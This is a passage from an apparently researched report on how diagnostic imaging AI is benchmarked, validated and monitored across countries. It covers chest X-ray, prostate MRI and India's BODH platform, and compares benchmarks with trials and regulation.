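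London's patients have roots in many parts of the world, but one programme photographs all their eyes and grades the images. This makes it easier to separate the effect of ancestry from that of equipment than in a test where each country uses its own cameras and graders. But the platform cannot show how well a product would work with a handheld camera in rural India, or on patients who have never had an eye examination.

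### A chest X-ray challenge with 79 outside images

The CXR-LT challenge, run by a team led from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, sends the images to the developers instead. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the third edition as a multi-centre benchmark of more than 145,000 chest X-rays. Nearly all of these are training images from PadChest, the collection from Alicante in Spain. Entrants could download the test images but not the diagnoses. The organisers scored their answers and posted the results on a leaderboard.

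| Part of the challenge | Findings to detect | Test images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 30 findings included in the training labels | 1,400 | Alicante |
| Task 2, internal | 6 findings left out of the training labels | 305 | Alicante |
| Task 2, external | The same 6 findings | 79 | NIH, Maryland |

Only the last row tests transfer to another hospital. If each of the 79 images shows one of the six findings, there are about 13 images per finding. For a model that detects a finding in 80% of those images, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

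The reference standard for these images is also uncertain. Two radiologists independently read 159 candidate images and agreed that 30 showed at least one of the six findings. They disagreed on another 53, and a third radiologist accepted 49 of those. The first two readers had disagreed on 49 of the 79 images (62%) in the final external test. Every image in the test shows at least one of the six findings, so the test cannot measure how often a model wrongly reports a finding in a healthy person.

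The challenge ranks models by mean average precision. For each finding, the organisers sort the images from the highest score to the lowest. If n images show the finding, and the k-th of them is in position r(k), then

average precision = (1/n) × [1/r(1) + 2/r(2) + … + n/r(n)]

For example, if two images show scoliosis and a model ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. The organisers average this figure over all the findings. Like AUC, the result depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose threshold fails in Maryland can keep its place in the ranking. The leaderboard also shows calibration and results at a fixed threshold, but these do not count towards the ranking.

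Unlike AUC, average precision depends on prevalence. A model that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the finding. A difference between the Spanish and American results could therefore come partly from how common each finding was in the two sets.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models trained on both images and text did better on familiar and unfamiliar findings, but that rare findings at a second hospital remain hard to detect. Some of that advantage may come from earlier exposure to the test images. The organisers removed overlaps between their own training and test sets, but both collections have been public for years, so entrants may have started from models already trained on them.

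### Prostate MRI in 12 countries

In October 2026, several outlets reported that an AI model for prostate MRI had matched experts internationally but did worse on poor-quality scans. They were covering the SCARLET-1 study, published in *Radiology* as *Artificial intelligence for prostate cancer detection and screening on MRI in global populations* (2026). Its researchers had published their plan a year earlier in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025).

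Researchers gathered scans centrally and trained a model called PI-CAI-2B on about 18,400 of them, from 26 cities in 14 countries, including Nairobi, Hanoi and Guangzhou. They tested it on 1,974 men from 20 other cities who had taken part in three earlier trials. The model had to detect cancers serious enough to need attention, defined as Gleason grade group 2 or higher, a grade that pathologists assign by examining tissue under a microscope. The figures for the model and the radiologists come from Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, and Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*.

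| Trial | Men | AUC | Model agreed with the accepted diagnosis | Average radiologist agreed | Men with no biopsy or follow-up result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (11 countries, men with suspected cancer) | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.4% | About 33% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Stockholm) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% | Not stated | About 67% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, London area) | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% | 72.8% | About 59% |

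Under the published plan, the model's lead of about 15 points is over an estimate for an average radiologist, based on 62 radiologists who had read 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans in an earlier study. The lead therefore does not mean that the model beat the doctors at these hospitals. The researchers conclude only that the model performed comparably to standard radiology.

The last column matters because doctors rarely biopsy men whose MRI scans look clear. For those men, the accepted diagnosis was the opinion of at least two expert radiologists. A cancer that the experts had missed therefore counted as a disagreement if the model flagged it and as an agreement if the model missed it too. Saha and colleagues measured agreement because they could not calculate accuracy for everyone without knowing who had cancer.

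The same threshold had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies in the two screening trials. Hall reports that in Stockholm the model found 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the London trial it found about as many serious cancers as the radiologists, with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The patients differed, because Stockholm's men had an MRI after a blood test, whereas the London trial used MRI as a first test. The radiologists may also have differed. If Stockholm's were more reluctant to recommend a biopsy, the same model would recommend more biopsies relative to them.

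### Did scan quality or chance cause the differences between sites?

Yesil reports that the model's AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones. Age, ethnicity and other patient characteristics changed the AUC by an average of only 0.02. AuntMinnie describes a study at one Dutch hospital in which radiologists' accuracy also rose, from 77% to 85%, as image quality improved.

Ordinary hospitals may have more poor scans than the PRIME trial did. Giganti, Ng and colleagues (2023, *Global variation in magnetic resonance imaging quality of the prostate*) checked hospitals' scans for that trial and asked for changes where needed, after which 62 of 64 scanners earned the top quality score. SCARLET-1 also excluded men whose scans were incomplete. The model's average performance at a hospital with many poor scans could be lower than the PRIME result suggests.

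The differences between sites are less convincing. Of 25 sites, 28% had an AUC below 0.80 and 32% had one of 0.90 or more, which Yesil calls severe performance gaps. But PRIME's 476 men came from 18 cities, an average of 26 per city. If eight of the 26 men at a site had serious cancer and the model's true AUC was 0.86 everywhere, it would score below 0.80 at about a quarter of such sites and 0.90 or more at about a third by chance alone. If most of the 25 sites were that small, the reported spread is about what chance would produce, so it is not evidence that the model fails at particular hospitals.

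The small effect of ethnicity suggests that the model ranks patients about equally well across ethnic groups, but at a single threshold it could still miss cancer at different rates in different groups. The Stockholm trial did not record ethnicity. None of the external tests took place in Africa, although some of the training scans came from Nairobi.

### India's BODH

India's health minister launched BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, on 17 February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur built it with the National Health Authority, the agency that runs India's main public health insurance scheme. India's Press Information Bureau says in *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) that the platform is meant to test health AI before large-scale use. The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit* adds that BODH will use anonymised health data to assess performance, robustness,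 bias and how well models generalise.

The platform is designed to keep patients' records closed, despite "Open Data" in its name. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) describes a benchmarking platform from the same two organisations, presumably BODH, in which data stays at its source and moves only with the patient's consent. In such a system, as in MedPerf, the hospital receives the model, runs it on its own records and returns only scores. Officials have not explained who would supply the correct diagnoses, how the platform would compare patient groups, or when patients would be asked for consent.

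BODH does not appear to have published any datasets or model scores, or named any participating hospitals, by early December 2026. In May, three months after the launch, Rediff still described the platform as being developed. Its first use may be checking insurance claims rather than diagnosis, because officials linked it to the insurance scheme, which processes nearly 40,000 claims a day. Testing AI on claims would not measure whether it can detect tuberculosis.

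Sunil Kumar Barnwal, who heads the National Health Authority, argues that models trained abroad may fail in India because its diseases, patients and medical practice differ. BODH could test that claim. It covers only India, but it could include very different facilities, from teaching hospitals to district clinics.

### Which failures could each platform miss?

FIND's results are the easiest to interpret because laboratory tests can confirm tuberculosis. The other evaluations with published results depend at least partly on experts' readings of the images, so they could miss errors that the models share with the experts, as well as the failures listed in the table.

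| Platform or study | Test images | What moves | Main score | Who sees the results | Failures it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Almost 20,000 chest X-rays, five WHO regions | Software to images | Sensitivity and specificity for tuberculosis | The public, by product | Other lung diseases; problems that arise only in routine clinics |
| FeTS 2022 | 2,625 brain MRI cases, 32 institutions | Models to images | Overlap and distance between outlines | The public, with numbered institutions | False alarms in people without a tumour; gaps by age, sex or scanner |
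| London platform | Retinal photographs from one screening programme | Software to images | Detection of diabetic retinopathy | The public, by product | Failures caused by other countries' cameras, clinics or disease patterns |
| CXR-LT 2026 | 1,784 chest X-rays, two hospitals | Images to developers | Mean average precision | The public, on a leaderboard | Bad thresholds; all but very large losses at the second hospital |
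| SCARLET-1 | 1,974 prostate MRI scans, 12 countries | Images to researchers | Agreement with the accepted diagnosis | Journal readers | Cancers missed by both model and radiologists; failures in African hospitals or on incomplete scans |
| BODH | None published | Models to data, as planned | Not published | Not stated | Failures outside India; others unknown until it publishes its tests |

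## Is passing a benchmark enough to justify scale-up?

Scale-up is the move from a trial or pilot to routine use across many facilities. Nisheeth Srivastava guided the development of India's benchmarking platform, BODH. He expects it to replace randomised controlled trials as the default third-party audit of health AI before scale-up, in India and worldwide, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. In these trials, researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the software, then compare patients' outcomes.

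### The case for a benchmark as the gate

A benchmark can test many products on the same people. The seven-country tuberculosis study used one group of 3,901 adults to compare seven products, whereas a trial comparing all seven with ordinary care would need eight groups. The organisers have no product to sell, they test every product the same way, and no patient's treatment depends on the result. When a developer updates the software, the organisers can run the new version on the stored images within days. A trial takes longer, and the version it tests may be obsolete by the time it ends.

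A benchmark is especially good at ruling products out. If a product misses a third of the sick people at several sites, a health ministry does not need a trial to reject it.

Randomised trials are also uncommon today. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The 1,059 radiology devices had three registered trials between them.

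The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they probably missed some. But even if the true number were ten times higher, three-quarters of the devices would still have no registered trial. A platform like BODH would therefore mostly replace developers' own accuracy tests, which would be an improvement.

### What only a trial can show

The benefit of software depends on what doctors do with its answers. Suppose 100 sick people come to a hospital where the doctors would find 70 of them without the software. The software flags 90, and its misses are unrelated to the doctors' misses. Both would then find 63 of the patients, only the software would find 27, only the doctors would find 7, and neither would find 3.

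| What the doctors do | Sick people found |
|---|---|
| Act on every alert and keep looking for themselves | 97 |
| Accept the software's answer every time | 90 |
| Act on 13% of alerts about patients they did not suspect | About 74 |
| Ignore the software | 70 |

The software's sensitivity on a benchmark would be 90% in all four cases. The 13% is the share of alerts from a real system, the Epic Sepsis Model, that staff at one large American health system acknowledged in 2023, according to Mirugwe. The model uses patients' records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

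Stored data can make software look more accurate than it is. The same model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used information from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection. Chest drains can inflate an X-ray model's accuracy in the same way, because they are placed after a doctor has diagnosed the problem.

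Mirugwe contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. Deaths from sepsis fell in a study of TREWS at several hospitals, but the study was not randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the benefit.

In imaging, the Tanzanian retinopathy trial is a better example. Specialist visits nearly doubled because results came quickly and were discussed in person, which no benchmark includes.

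Trial results may not carry over to other settings either. Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials, of which 23 took place only in the United States and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. A trial in Boston is weak evidence of how doctors in Kampala would use the same product. Srivastava's prediction is therefore reasonable for comparing the accuracy of products, but a benchmark cannot replace a trial for measuring patient outcomes.

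### Objections and replies

A new facility may differ from every facility in the benchmark. Datta's *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat* describes a chest X-ray system that was 95% accurate at a private hospital in Delhi. At a rural health centre with an older X-ray machine and no radiologist, its reports were so poor that the team shut the project down. Datta does not name the hospital or give figures for the failure, so the case is only an illustration. The system had never been tested on a benchmark with rural sites, which might have exposed the problem. But as the earlier calculation showed, even a model that passes in five randomly chosen countries could still fail in almost half of all countries, so each new facility has to check the model for itself.

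Software, equipment and staff also change after the test. A benchmark is cheap to repeat when the software is updated, but it cannot detect that a clinic has replaced its X-ray machine or that a new technician positions patients differently.

Developers may tune their models to the test. Hidden test images and a limit on entries reduce this risk. Millennium Post says that developers will also be able to train models inside BODH, taking away the adjusted weights but no patient data. If the same hospitals supply the training and test images, a model could still pass by learning shortcuts specific to those hospitals. The operators could prevent this by reserving some hospitals for testing.

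Wealthy hospitals can supply data most easily, so their patients may dominate the test. Organisers can publish results for each site and pay district clinics to take part, but a benchmark that depends on volunteers will keep this bias.

The hardest objection to further testing is that it delays diagnoses. In a hypothetical group of clinics with no radiologist, staff see 100 people with tuberculosis a month and find 50 of them. Software would raise that to 80, so six months of extra testing would leave 180 people undiagnosed whom the software would have found. But if the software performed like the children's pneumonia model in Bangladesh, which found 6% of cases at its original threshold, staff who relied on it would find 6 people a month instead of 50. Over six months, they would miss 264 people they would have found without it.

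Clinics can reduce both risks by first using the software only to add referrals. Staff still refer everyone they would have referred before, plus the people the software flags. The software then cannot lower the number of cases found, as long as staff stay alert and the laboratory can handle the extra samples.

### Local validation

Local validation means testing a model on a facility's own patients before using it there. A small test can catch a severe failure. Suppose a clinic runs the software on 20 people with confirmed disease and rejects it if it finds fewer than 15. Software with a true sensitivity of 50% would fail 98% of the time, and software with a sensitivity of 90% only 1% of the time. But the test would usually miss a moderate failure, since software with a sensitivity of 80% would fail only one time in five.

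Choosing a threshold takes more patients. The WHO toolkit's figure of 138 confirmed cases gives a margin of about five points. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that a clinic checking women and men separately needs 139 confirmed cases of each sex. At a prevalence of 10%, that means testing about 2,800 people. Few district clinics could do this alone, but several with similar patients and the same type of machine could pool their cases.

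### Silent running

In silent running, the software scores every new patient, but the clinic's staff do not see the results. Unlike a test on stored images, this exposes the software to blurred pictures, power cuts and lost connections. The software's errors cannot harm anyone because nobody acts on them.

Technical problems show up quickly. If the software processes 300 patients in a row without a failure, its true failure rate is very likely below 1%. With 600 patients, a clinic can estimate to within about four percentage points what share of patients the software would refer, which is precise enough to see whether the clinic's laboratory could handle the referrals.

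Measuring sensitivity takes as many sick people as local validation does, and the same patients can be used for both. The clinic must also give the reference test to a random sample of people whom both the staff and the software cleared, or it will not learn about the cases they both missed. Silent running cannot show how staff would respond to the software's results.

### Monitoring after launch

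Once the software is in use, the simplest measure to watch is the share of patients it flags. If that share rises from 30% to 40%, about 200 patients are enough to make the change clear. The cause might be a new machine, a software update or a real outbreak, so someone has to investigate. A steady share does not prove the software is safe, because extra false alarms can hide a fall in the number of sick people it finds.

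Finding missed cases requires testing people whom the software cleared. Where prevalence is 10%, software with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity misses disease in about one of every 64 people it clears, so testing 640 of them would find about 10 missed cases. If sensitivity had dropped to 80%, the same number of tests would find about 20, usually a large enough difference to notice. Where prevalence is 1%, one cleared person in 694 is sick, and finding 10 missed cases would take almost 7,000 tests. Programmes for rare diseases would need to combine results from many clinics.

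Datta also recommends regularly retesting models on new local data and collecting reports from the nurses, technicians and junior doctors who use them. These staff may be the first to notice a problem, though they cannot see the patients who were wrongly cleared and went home.

Diagnostic AI should be monitored most closely in the first year after authorisation. Mirugwe cites a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, some repeatedly, and others may have had faults that nobody noticed. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, mostly because of diagnostic errors.

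### Should countries build their own systems?

Terespolsky and colleagues argue that public institutions in southern Africa should develop their own software for former miners. Silicosis is rare worldwide, so companies have little reason to build a product for it. Adapting an imported model with a small local dataset may not help enough, because the adapted model can keep biases from its original training. A public team also has less reason than a company to hide its system's failures.

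*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* defines data sovereignty as the power of the institutions closest to patients to decide how they collect data, who may use it, how models are tested and who benefits. This differs from data localisation, a legal rule about where data is stored or processed. The article proposes that low- and middle-income countries share a system for grading datasets while each keeps custody of its own data. They could also tie payment to test results. England's NHS AI Award, for example, releases its final funds only if a product meets accuracy and fairness targets on a national collection of chest images.

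The case against local development rests on cost and scale. Google's developers used about 130,000 photographs to train their retinopathy system, while the miners' collection has about 2,000 X-rays. If Liberia's two radiologists of 2015 had labelled 100,000 images at two minutes each, it would have taken them about ten months, with no time left for patients. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* suggests paying for the upkeep of datasets with development loans, grants and a small levy on AI-assisted tests, but acknowledges that nobody has published figures for the financial return. *Who Should Make Sure AI Reaches Everyone?*, from the imaging informatics society SIIM, notes that the more basic question in poorer settings is often whether a hospital has the infrastructure to run any such tool.

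Terespolsky and colleagues reply that the savings from a mass-market product disappear if it misdiagnoses the local population. This applies only to products that fail, and several imported ones have worked well. CAD4TB met the WHO target at a South African clinic, and commercial software detected silicosis well in the former miners. Terespolsky and colleagues have not shown that a locally built system does better on the same patients.

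A country can keep control of its data and test every product it buys without building its own. A few thousand well-documented test images cost much less than a training set and remain useful when the country changes supplier. The case for building a model is strongest for diseases like silicosis, which offer companies little profit. Small countries with the same problem could share the work.

### What the rules require

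The European Union has the most explicit rule on local data, although the rule does not require a test at each hospital. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act says that the data used to train and test high-risk systems must take account of the geographical setting where the systems will be used. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current version, which includes amendments from July 2026. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, the duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and developers can combine datasets to meet the Act's requirements on who is represented. The Act's introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, adds that regulators should presume a developer has met the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the intended setting.

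Article 10 does not yet bind makers of medical imaging software. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most such products count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them under EU device law. The high-risk rules were due to cover them from August 2027, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, moved that to 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one has appeared, on quality management. The rules may change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

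In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which makers must show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require a new prospective trial. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 took this route. The FDA also lets makers get specified software updates approved in advance, and 28 of the 168 devices had a plan for this. On patient data, the agency has mainly used guidance. OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA-cleared clinical AI or machine learning devices for dementia* reports that FDA principles from 2021 encourage representative data, and that guidance from 2025 suggests makers report patients' demographics or explain why they are missing.

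China requires local trials for devices in its highest risk class, according to Mirugwe. India's 2025 draft guidance puts AI imaging in a class that requires clinical validation. SAHI, India's national strategy for AI in health, sets policy, so binding requirements would have to come from device law.

WHO can only advise. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, its guidance is that developers should state a product's intended use, validate it on representative external data and strengthen monitoring after launch. WHO does not always wait for strong evidence, and endorsed tuberculosis software even though it rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

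These rules leave a gap for countries without a strong regulator. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that companies routinely use FDA authorisation to sell their products abroad, and that many low- and middle-income countries rely on foreign decisions like these. FDA authorisation does not require data from those countries.

### How many device makers disclose whose images they used?

A hospital abroad could judge a product better if it knew which patients were in the maker's data. Three studies counted how often that information is public. For comparison, the table also includes an earlier review that Almarie and colleagues cite.

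| Study | What it examined | Share disclosing patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 | 4.5% gave demographic characteristics |
| Earlier review | 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023 | 3.6% gave race or ethnicity |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices authorised in 2024 | 43.5% gave sex; 15.5% gave race or ethnicity |
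| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies of 252 radiology products | 72% gave numbers by age, sex or race; 14% also gave results for those groups |

The first two rows describe mostly the same devices. Disclosure of race seems to have improved in 2024, but five in six device summaries still lacked it. The FDA may hold details it does not publish, so these figures measure what a hospital can find out rather than what makers know.

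Other basic facts are often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 81.6% of summaries omitted the number of test sites and 53.3% omitted the number of patients. Where reported, the medians were four sites and 300 patients. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of devices' official statements of use do not mention patients' age, so a clinic may not learn from them whether a product suits children.

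Walston and colleagues show how much an overall figure can hide. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is a group's share of the sick people, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

1 − (1 − S) / x

or zero if this is negative. They apply it to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, in studies where 47% of the patients were women. Its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. They used women's share of all patients, however, and the formula needs their share of the sick. If only 30% of the sick people were women, the minimum would be 47%. For a group that makes up 14% of the sick, the product could miss everyone. These are worst cases, but without results by group a buyer cannot rule them out.

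### From benchmark to wide use

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: a test on diverse stored data before authorisation, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of authorisation, and a multicentre trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards. They chose 500 partly because most existing trials are smaller, which is not a statistical reason. At a prevalence of 10%, about 50 of the 500 people would have the disease, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be eight percentage points.

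The right size for a trial depends on the outcome it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 13,500 people, far more than 2,000. Detecting a doubling in specialist visits, as in Tanzania, takes only about 190 people with referable disease. Researchers would need more people in both cases if they randomised clinics instead of patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

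The following path combines these proposals with the calculations above.

| Stage | Approximate size | Evidence that the stage is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-country benchmark | 100 to 400 sick people per site | Only three of seven tuberculosis products met the WHO target |
| Local validation | 20 sick people to catch a gross failure; about 140 to set a threshold | CAD4TB needed very different thresholds in a South African clinic and a national survey |
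| Silent running | 300 to 600 consecutive patients | Indirect: light and power problems made 26% of retinal images unreadable in northern India until staff fixed them |
| Limited use, with clinics or patients randomised | About 200 sick people for a large change in care; many thousands of patients for deaths | The Tanzanian trial found a benefit that accuracy tests could not measure |
| Wide use with monitoring | Monthly checks of the share flagged; regular tests of cleared patients | In Manila, eight months of results led the team to raise its threshold |

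The evidence supports each stage separately, and silent running has the least. Where treatment is already known to work, as it is for tuberculosis, a trial can count how many people start treatment instead of waiting to count deaths. Not every clinic needs to repeat all five stages. Once such a trial has succeeded in similar clinics, a new clinic could go from local validation and silent running straight to monitored use. It should return to local validation after a change of X-ray machine or a major software update.
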